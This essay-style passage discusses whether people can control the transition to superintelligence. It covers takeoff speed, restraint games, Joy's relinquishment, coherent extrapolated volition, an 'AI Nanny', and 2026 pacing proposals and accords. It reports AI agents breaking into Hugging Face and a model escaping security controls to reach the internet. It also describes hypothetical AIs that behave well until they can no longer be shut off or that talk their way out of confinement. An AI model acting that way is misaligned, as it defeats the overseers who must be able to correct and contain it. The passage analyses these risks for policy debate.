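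Better tools could also reveal harms sooner. One challenge listed in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is using AI to improve what society knows without letting it distort that knowledge. AI systems could search medical records or test other AI systems much faster than people can. But people would then be relying on the technology they were trying to control to find its own faults, and they would need an independent way to check the results.

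Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but rarely engage with his remedies. His main remedy was corrigibility, or preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover and undo cheaply. He also recommended keeping several options open, choosing designs that still work tolerably if the forecasts behind them are wrong, and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. He therefore preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

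Advanced AI does badly by that last standard because it depends on a few enormous data centres. Yet a government can inspect or switch off a few large sites more easily than a million small ones, and nobody can recall a program once millions of people have copies. Small units, which make power stations and factories easier to correct, may therefore make software harder to correct.

Collingridge also cared about who exercises control. Genus and Stirling read his work as an attempt to give people outside the established interests more influence over technology. A company whose machines obeyed it perfectly would control them in the engineering sense, but everyone else might have no say in where the transition led.

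### How long would people have?

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it hard if it takes days or months and soft if it takes years or decades. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on the subject, reports his three categories: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). It also gives his formula:

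rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given effort. People who want more time can try to reduce the effort, for example by limiting computing power. They have less influence over recalcitrance, which depends mostly on how hard the remaining problems are.

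The length of the takeoff determines which institutions can respond. In a takeoff of minutes, only safeguards already in place could work. In a takeoff of months, a company could shut down a system and a government could issue emergency orders. Courts, elections and treaties would matter only if the takeoff lasted years.

In 1998, Max More gave several reasons to expect a slow transition. He thought a superintelligence's dependence on money and cooperation would hold it back. He also doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything better, because human-level minds already exist and cognitive scientists have not managed to make themselves much more intelligent. A faster thinker, he argued, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

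More's comparison is weaker than it looks, because scientists cannot copy themselves or edit their own brains, and a machine researcher might be able to do both. His point about experiments is stronger, and the limits on computing power in AI research support it. If he is right, people would have time to correct mistakes. They would also have some leverage, because the machine would need suppliers and customers, who could refuse to deal with it.

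Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, also expects a slower transition but comes to the opposite conclusion about control. In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), he considers a five-minute takeoff unlikely because somebody would notice the machine ordering hardware or using the network strangely. He expects the rise from slightly below human level to far above it to take a few years, but still thinks nobody could stop it.

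In Goertzel's example, a machine makes a fortune on the financial markets and buys the cooperation of Azerbaijan's leaders. The country attacks nobody, but it gets richer, sells software and builds up ordinary defences while the machine keeps improving itself. Goertzel doubts that the United States would risk a world war to destroy a peaceful country "just for being smart and getting rich". The machine might not even need to scheme, because governments and companies would push to use it for profit and prestige. He concludes that only a worldwide anti-AI dictatorship or a war that destroyed modern society could prevent the takeoff, and he would not want to prevent it anyway.

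The example leaves out the options between doing nothing and dropping nuclear bombs. Other countries could stop selling chips to Azerbaijan, close their markets to the trader or cut the cables that carry its orders. Goertzel is more convincing about motives. While a machine still depends on people, they can refuse to help it, but those who profit from it have a strong reason to keep helping.

One of his readers questioned whether anyone would notice the early signs. Major AI systems often run for months, the reader wrote, and the researchers go home at night and may want the system to succeed. A machine intelligent enough to know that people could switch it off might behave well until they no longer could. Several years of observation would then give people false confidence.

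A slow takeoff makes control possible but not necessarily likely. For example, scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and governments have had decades to act, but the concentration is still rising. Governments still lack agreement about who should bear the cost of reducing emissions.

### A law that takes 39 months

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, 39 months later. In June 2026 Anthropic put the time in which the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles at roughly four months. At that pace, 39 months contain almost ten doublings:

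2^(39/4) ≈ 860

If AI systems could complete one-hour tasks when the Commission proposed a law, they could complete tasks of about five working months by the time it entered into force, an increase of close to a thousandfold. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, links the Collingridge dilemma to this "pacing" problem and cites cryptocurrencies, which spread long before governments had worked out how to regulate them. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to leave no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

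The 860-fold increase illustrates the problem but does not measure it. It is based on a recent doubling time. METR's average for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, which would give a 50-fold increase over the period in which the recent rate gives 860-fold. Also, a system that can complete tasks 860 times as long is not therefore 860 times as dangerous, and it does not make a law 860 times as outdated. For example, a rule that forbids a company to deceive its customers applies whether the company's system is weak or strong.

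Legislators can also correct a law while they are writing it. The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and negotiators added some after ChatGPT appeared. The finished act lets the Commission adjust certain technical thresholds without a new law. Regulators can act even faster when they already have the powers they need. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI restored the service in April after making changes.

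Four months was fast enough in that case because the harm was limited and reversible. The same authority would be too slow, by the formula for tolerable delay, for a problem that doubled every week, because in four months the problem would double about 17 times and grow roughly 130,000-fold.

### Does competition make the singularity unstoppable?

Vinge gives a reason to think that even plenty of time would not help. He writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Likewise, he argues that safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, so buyers would prefer the dangerous version.

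The argument about safety rules is too general, because safety can be a competitive advantage when failures hurt the customer. Better brakes allowed railways to run faster and heavier trains, and airlines could not sell tickets if their planes often crashed. But the market gives a seller little reason to prevent harm to outsiders, who would be the main victims of an uncontrolled superintelligence.

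The wider argument depends on how much governments fear a superintelligence, as a small model can show. Suppose two countries could each build one. Each country values the present situation at 100, winning the race at 150, losing it at 20 and a catastrophe that kills everyone at 0. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if one country builds alone and 50% if they race, in which case each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for a country, depending on what both do.

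| | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country refrains | 100 | 12 |
| This country builds | 90 | 42.5 |

Both countries build if each expects the other to, as Vinge predicts, but both do better by refraining if each is confident that the other will refrain. If the catastrophe risk from a single builder were 20%, building alone would be worth 120, and even countries that trusted each other would build. The same is true for any risk below one third. Competition therefore makes the race hard to stop if governments expect to survive winning it. If they were terrified, mutual restraint could hold, contrary to Vinge's claim, provided that each country could check what the other was doing.

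Restraint is harder with more competitors, because it takes only one that thinks the risk is small to start the race. The model also treats a country as a single decision-maker, but companies and officials may gain from a race that their country would be better off avoiding.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, rejects the idea of inevitability, saying, "I do not think the technology is creating itself." One of his reasons is that people who believe in human agency can build an economy in which they earn their own way and invent their own lives. That is a good reason to hope the belief is true, but it isn't evidence for it. He is right that engineers and investors make the decisions, but Vinge can accept that because his argument is about competition between people. Lanier's denial therefore counts more against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

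The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between these two. He argued that society shapes a technological system mostly while the system is young, and that the system increasingly shapes society as it grows and becomes established. On this view, people can influence a system most easily at the stage when, according to Collingridge, its effects are hardest to foresee.

In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the fairly near future, which leaves open other outcomes, including a catastrophe that comes first.

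### Cases of restraint

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter rules for experiments that might be more dangerous. The United States adopted official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in later years as the feared harms did not appear.

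The biologists acted before anyone was hurt, and they corrected the rules as they learned more, much as Collingridge would recommend. But the general pause lasted only about seven months and was meant to make the research safe enough to continue. Competition also strained the rules. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing another group to isolate the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified.

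The restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has produced a confirmed case since. This contradicts the idea that people always do whatever technology allows. It is weaker evidence against Vinge's argument, because a cloned child gives its makers no economic or military advantage, and the high failure rate in animals made the attempt repellent as well as difficult.

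Weapons are a harder test. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspection, and then secretly expanded its programme. By contrast, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after their 1963 treaty, despite bitter rivalry. Each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. Two cases prove little, but they fit the model, in which restraint depends on being able to check whether others comply.

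Superintelligence would offer far larger rewards than cloning, and many more people would have a financial interest in it than in the genetics of 1975. Developers also can't test a finished superintelligence in a sealed laboratory as safely as biologists can test weakened bacteria. However, the most advanced AI systems need so much hardware and electricity that only a few organisations can build them, so governments would have fewer developers to watch. That advantage will shrink if better algorithms achieve the same results with less hardware.

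### Vinge's avalanche

Vinge argues that nobody can prevent the singularity, but he adds that people start it. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things", he writes, and people are free to set the initial conditions so that events turn out less badly. He admits, though, that it may not be clear which push is the right one.

Choosing when and where to start a process gives less control than being able to correct it as it runs. Ski patrols, for example, use explosives to set off small avalanches while the slopes are closed. They can't steer the snow once it moves or predict the path of each block, but they know the shape of the valley and have seen many avalanches there. Nobody has seen a singularity or has comparable knowledge of what would constrain one.

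If an attempt to steer the transition is equally likely to help or to harm, and the possible gain equals the possible loss, there is no reason to make it. Even a little knowledge changes this, since an attempt that is right 60% of the time is better than none. If a wrong attempt would do twice as much harm as a right one would do good, people need to be more than two-thirds sure that it will help. They can act on weaker evidence if they can undo it later.

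Vinge preferred to push for intelligence amplification, but in the end he was sure only that people should consider it, because it "may give us more options". Collingridge had also recommended keeping options open when people must choose before the consequences are known.

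## Which ways of controlling the transition have been proposed and tried?

Writers have proposed giving up dangerous research, building machines with good goals, raising human intelligence, creating a machine guardian, choosing which inventions come first, and preparing institutions. In 2026 AI companies tried short pauses and outside inspectors, and governments announced voluntary agreements. By early December, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law limiting how fast AI may improve.

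Another safeguard is to lock a superintelligence in a sealed computer. Vinge thought this impractical because a much faster mind could eventually give its keepers advice that would incidentally free it.

### Giving up dangerous research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued that people should stop developing some technologies. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired (2000), deals with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He worried most that their products might copy themselves. Unlike an atomic bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a robot that builds more robots could spread. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and government laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, using ideas that anyone could copy.

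Joy called his remedy relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected defensive shields, such as the immune system proposed by Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology. Drexler's system would use tiny machines to destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack living things by mistake, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body.

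Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons took enormous effort to invent but were easy to copy, so the research could have armed America's enemies. Joy expected commercial technologies to be harder to police, because inspectors would have to look into company secrets to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

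The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty that followed. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the Extropians' website, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil answered more fully in *The Singularity Is Near*, arguing that dangerous abilities come from thousands of small, useful steps in many fields, so people could avoid them only by giving up nearly all technical progress. He argued that this would require a totalitarian government, deprive the world of many cures, and leave secret research to the least responsible people.

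Kurzweil accepted narrow bans, for example on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, but otherwise relied on defences. Computer viruses also copy themselves, and antivirus software has kept the damage tolerable without anyone giving up computers. But defenders learned to fight viruses through thousands of failures, and nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. Kurzweil conceded that there is no absolute protection against AI more intelligent than people.

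Joy's proposal looks more practical for AI than for germs, at least while the most capable systems need enormous data centres that inspectors can easily find.

### Machines that want what people would want

If people will not stop building more intelligent machines, they could try to give these machines the right goals. Yudkowsky calls a machine "friendly AI" if it benefits people and continues to do so as it improves itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he tried to say what such a machine should aim for.

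He starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. Suppose someone is looking for a diamond and takes box A, but the diamond is in box B. The person decided on A, yet in another sense wanted B, and would have taken it with better information. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting volition. The machine would work out humanity's volition roughly as follows:

1. It predicts what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", a condition that LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes in full.
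2. It repeats the prediction, since people who had changed in this way might want to change further.
3. It looks for wishes on which the improved people would agree.
4. It adopts those wishes as its own goals.

Tarleton (2010) explains in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* why this approach might be better than programming one moral theory into the machine. Philosophers do not agree on a theory, and a mistake in the chosen one could become permanent. For example, if ancient Athenians had built an all-powerful machine around their values, it might have preserved slavery forever.

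People's values may not converge, however much they know. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine act only where their values converge and leave people to settle the rest. It could deflect an asteroid, because nearly everyone would want that, but it could not settle a dispute between two countries that would both still claim the same city after any amount of reflection.

Checking the result would also be difficult. People would gain little if the machine's prediction matched what they already believe, and if it differed, they could not easily tell whether it reflected wisdom or a programming error. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the predicted outcome with the power only to veto it, but that person would have the same difficulty judging it.

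He also did not think anyone knew how to build the machine. He wrote that with ordinary programming skills the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". He expected the paper to remain current for about a month, until his next unexpected insight, but then added a note that the insight had taken two days. According to LessWrong, he soon considered the proposal obsolete, partly because he had confused a procedure for starting a friendly AI with a description of a nice place to live. The proposal has lasted better as a statement of the problem. AI companies now train models on people's ratings and on written principles, which capture what people approve of today rather than what they would approve of on reflection.

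### Raising human intelligence too

Vinge preferred to make people more capable alongside their machines. In his 1993 paper, he suggested research projects that nobody would have thought dangerous. Programmers could design software that used a person's intuition at each step of solving a hard problem. Artists could work with computers, and groups could use networks to think better than their members could alone. He also proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, because programs could already beat nearly everyone and hardly anybody had asked how well a person could play with a program's help.

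Chess players have tried the experiment of competing with computer help. Garry Kasparov played such a match in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had machines. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and when. This amplification worked for some years, but chess programs kept improving while the people using them did not, and by the late 2010s a person added little or nothing to the best programs.

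Kurzweil hopes to avoid this outcome by merging people with machines. He expects tiny devices in the brain to connect it to computers elsewhere, so that there would be no separate race of machines to control. Chalmers listed four possibilities for people in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Merging with machines is a form of integration, the only one of the four that would let people take a full part in such a world.

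One problem with merging people and machines is that the human part could become a tiny share of the whole. Suppose a person's machine part starts equal to the biological part and doubles in ability every year. After ten years it is 1,024 times as capable, and the biological part accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. Kurzweil argues that people already survive the gradual replacement of most of their cells, so someone who changed gradually would still be the same person. Even if he is right, human wishes might no longer guide what that person does.

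Brain implants are also far behind AI. In January 2024 the company Neuralink implanted its device in a patient for the first time, and the paralysed man learned to move a cursor with it. The implant restored a lost ability but did not make him more intelligent. Researchers need years to test implants on people, while developers can test new software in an afternoon, so intelligence amplification could keep up with AI only if somebody slowed AI development.

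### An AI Nanny

Goertzel suggested slowing the transition with a "powerful yet limited" AI system, whose explicit goal would be to keep things on the planet under control while people work out how to create a good singularity. His 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes this "AI Nanny" as having mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. He offered it as a plausible form of what Chalmers had called a motivational defeater, a decision not to create greater minds.

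GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* lists several unusual goals the Nanny would need. The Nanny would prevent any technology that might hinder it, reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, and hand over control to another AI at a fixed time. Goertzel suggested a limit of 200 years. He also wanted the Nanny to resist changing its own goals or quickly raising its intelligence.

The Nanny was supposed to allow time to solve the problems of friendly AI, but Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of those problems. A machine that can stop every dangerous project on Earth must be stronger than all its opponents, so a mistake in its goals would be as hard to correct as in any superintelligence.

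Goertzel can reply that delaying change is a simpler goal than bringing about the best possible future. But a guardian still has to judge which research is dangerous and how much force it may use to stop it. Surveillance software of ordinary ability would be easier to control, but its operators would have to watch every laboratory and data centre in the world. Goertzel acknowledged that a Nanny has its own risks and thought it might be a necessary evil. Two years later he wrote that he would not want to prevent a takeoff.

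### Defences first

Bostrom suggested in 2002 that people may have more influence over the order of inventions than over whether they happen. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and called this strategy differential technological development. It is compatible with Vinge's claim that competition makes some inventions unavoidable, because their order can still matter. For example, a vaccine is most useful if it exists before the germ escapes.

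If a dangerous technology arrives g years before the defence against it, and each of those years brings a chance p of catastrophe, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^g

If p is 2% and the gap is ten years, the risk is 18%. Delaying the danger by three years and bringing the defence forward by three shortens the gap to four years and cuts the risk to 8%. This reduction does not require stopping the dangerous technology permanently.

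Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for a similar strategy he called "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He favoured vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and better ways for the public to check claims. He wanted to avoid a central guardian like Goertzel's because he feared concentrated power as well as machines that escape human control.

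The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. Software that finds security flaws, for example, helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. A developer can give defenders the software some months before others get it. This works against thieves, but it would not help much against a machine that could find flaws itself faster than people could install repairs.

In January 2025, Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough. He proposed a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI computers would contain a chip that stopped them unless three international bodies provided new signatures every week. Manufacturers would have to install the chips before the emergency, and governments would have to trust the bodies that held the keys.

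### Institutions before the explosion

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect AI to compress a century of progress into a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they imagine the events of the past hundred years happening ten times as fast. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, but Kennedy and Khrushchev would have thought no faster than they did.

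They think new weapons may arrive together with dictators who need no human soldiers, a scramble for resources in space, and digital minds that might deserve rights. They therefore want people to prepare, for example by making it hard for any small group to seize power with AI, agreeing who may claim resources in space, and getting useful AI to government officials early.

Machines could be much better than people at designing institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many problems can wait for this help, but that some decisions will come before it is available. If a group has already seized power by then, it may not want advice on how to share it.

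Their strategy assumes that people can write useful rules for problems they have not yet met, which Collingridge doubted. General powers, like those Italy's regulator used against ChatGPT, are a safer choice than detailed rules.

### A letter, an essay and a pause

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not demand that anyone use it. An early copy of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and a later one had 1,386.

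The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, and reports that the signatories disagreed about what they were asking for. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach over panic in a crisis. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, commented that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

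On 12 September the head of one of these companies asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that it was needed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could have learned hardly anything about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He now argued that an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk.

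His plan had three parts:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that those governments comply.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for a slower pace of AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Hassabis had already proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and might one day coordinate a slowdown.

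The evaluators are the most important part of the plan, because rivals can restrain themselves only if each can check on the others. OpenAI promised to admit them too, and Anthropic has since begun to do so. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access that an employee has, partly to protect their trade secrets. Joy had predicted that verification would conflict with company secrecy.

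OpenAI made the most abrupt stop in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said the pause hurt its competitive position. The episode shows that a leading developer can stop on its own, at least for a while, but OpenAI was responding to a failure, and nobody required its rivals to wait.

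### Agreements without legal force

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

1. Controls inside the company, including checks that models do not break into other systems.
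2. An internal team that tests whether the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

The accord does not create a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. It also does not limit speed. An executive order issued the same day does bind federal agencies, but it concerns vocabulary. It requires them to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

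A few days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China. Amodei welcomed the channel, which could stop one country from mistaking a runaway program for a deliberate attack. But the channel does not restrict what either country builds, and a limit on development would also need a way to detect violations.

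### A waiting period for machines

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He asks instead for an American law with five elements, which La Nación summarises in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Companies would assess risks even before training a model, submit to independent tests, and admit embedded evaluators. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to build its successor. Regulators could block a model that passed a threshold of ability without matching safeguards.

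NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system in which developers would have to show that a model had particular safety properties before it could advance. The pace of progress would then depend on evidence of safety rather than on a fixed waiting period. A waiting period is much easier to enforce, but waiting 90 days does not in itself make a model safe.

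Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for its own models. The generation model shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose each machine is 1.5 times as capable as its predecessor and the work between waits takes no time.

| Wait | Most generations in a year | Largest gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 14 days | 26 | About 38,000-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | About 11-fold |
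| 90 days | 4 | About 5-fold |

Any fixed wait, like a training run that nobody can shorten, rules out infinite growth at a finite date. But a 14-day wait would hardly restrain an intelligence explosion, while a 90-day wait would slow it enough that lawmakers might keep up. In practice, the rest of the work on a new model still takes months. The shortest gap between Anthropic's leading models in the Forbes figures was 73 days, so a 14-day wait could lengthen it by about a fifth, and a 90-day wait could more than double it.

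The rule also needs to define what counts as a new model, since a company could avoid the wait by continually updating one model. A company could also make each generation a bigger step.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the safety work fell behind. More than a hundred employees are moving from work on new abilities to safety and security, and the company has repaired over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. The delay is only partial because smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of the time needed for one doubling. It is also only about an eighth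 of the one year that Amodei had said could make a large difference.

Hours later OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Developers would need stronger safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They reason that even an obedient machine is hard to control if nobody can understand its decisions. They do not say who would enforce the limits, which would also be difficult to measure without a single scale of ability for people and machines.

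### Those who reject a slowdown

Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears that China would take the lead, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The article also warns that rivals in a gold rush seldom restrain themselves. In its example, the Boeing 737 Max, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name the pursuit of profit as another obstacle.

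The fear of China has some basis, since Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting chip exports to China, but the restrictions would also give the Chinese government a reason to doubt American talk of cooperation.

Others suspect the motives behind the proposals. The conservative site Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the rules would serve Anthropic, because the likely auditors belong to a movement with close financial and personal ties to the company. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days before Amodei's second essay. A self-interested motive does not show that a rule is bad, and delaying Anthropic's next product would be unlikely to please its new shareholders. The objection is still a good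 reason for a public body to choose and pay the auditors.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, collects remarks by Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company. He complained that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Costly rules could also favour large companies that can afford many lawyers. Goertzel's Nanny has the same problem of oversight, since any authority strong enough to stop everyone else is dangerous if it makes a mistake or serves itself.

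Freedom Bunker also notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had supported the call for restraint. Supporting a coordinated slowdown does not commit a company to slowing down alone, but the releases show how little the September endorsements changed in practice.

### What is binding?

| 2026 | Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| July | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody |
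| September | OpenAI's pause | OpenAI, by its own decision |
| From September | Embedded evaluators | Companies that promised to admit them, with no legal penalty for refusing |
| September | US–China incident channel and dialogue | The two governments agreed to talk; neither accepted a limit on development |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily |
| 30 November | Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic, which can change either |
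| 30 November | Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | Nobody unless Congress passes it |

Some older laws do bind developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and the state can fine those that don't. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These laws force companies to disclose and manage dangers, but don't limit how fast they can develop AI.

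Mowshowitz doubts that reports alone will restrain a company that wants to evade the rules. He observes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions. He wants companies to remain liable in court for the harm they cause, and Amodei agrees that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. Lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent damage they could survive and pay for, but offer much less protection against a catastrophe that would destroy the courts.
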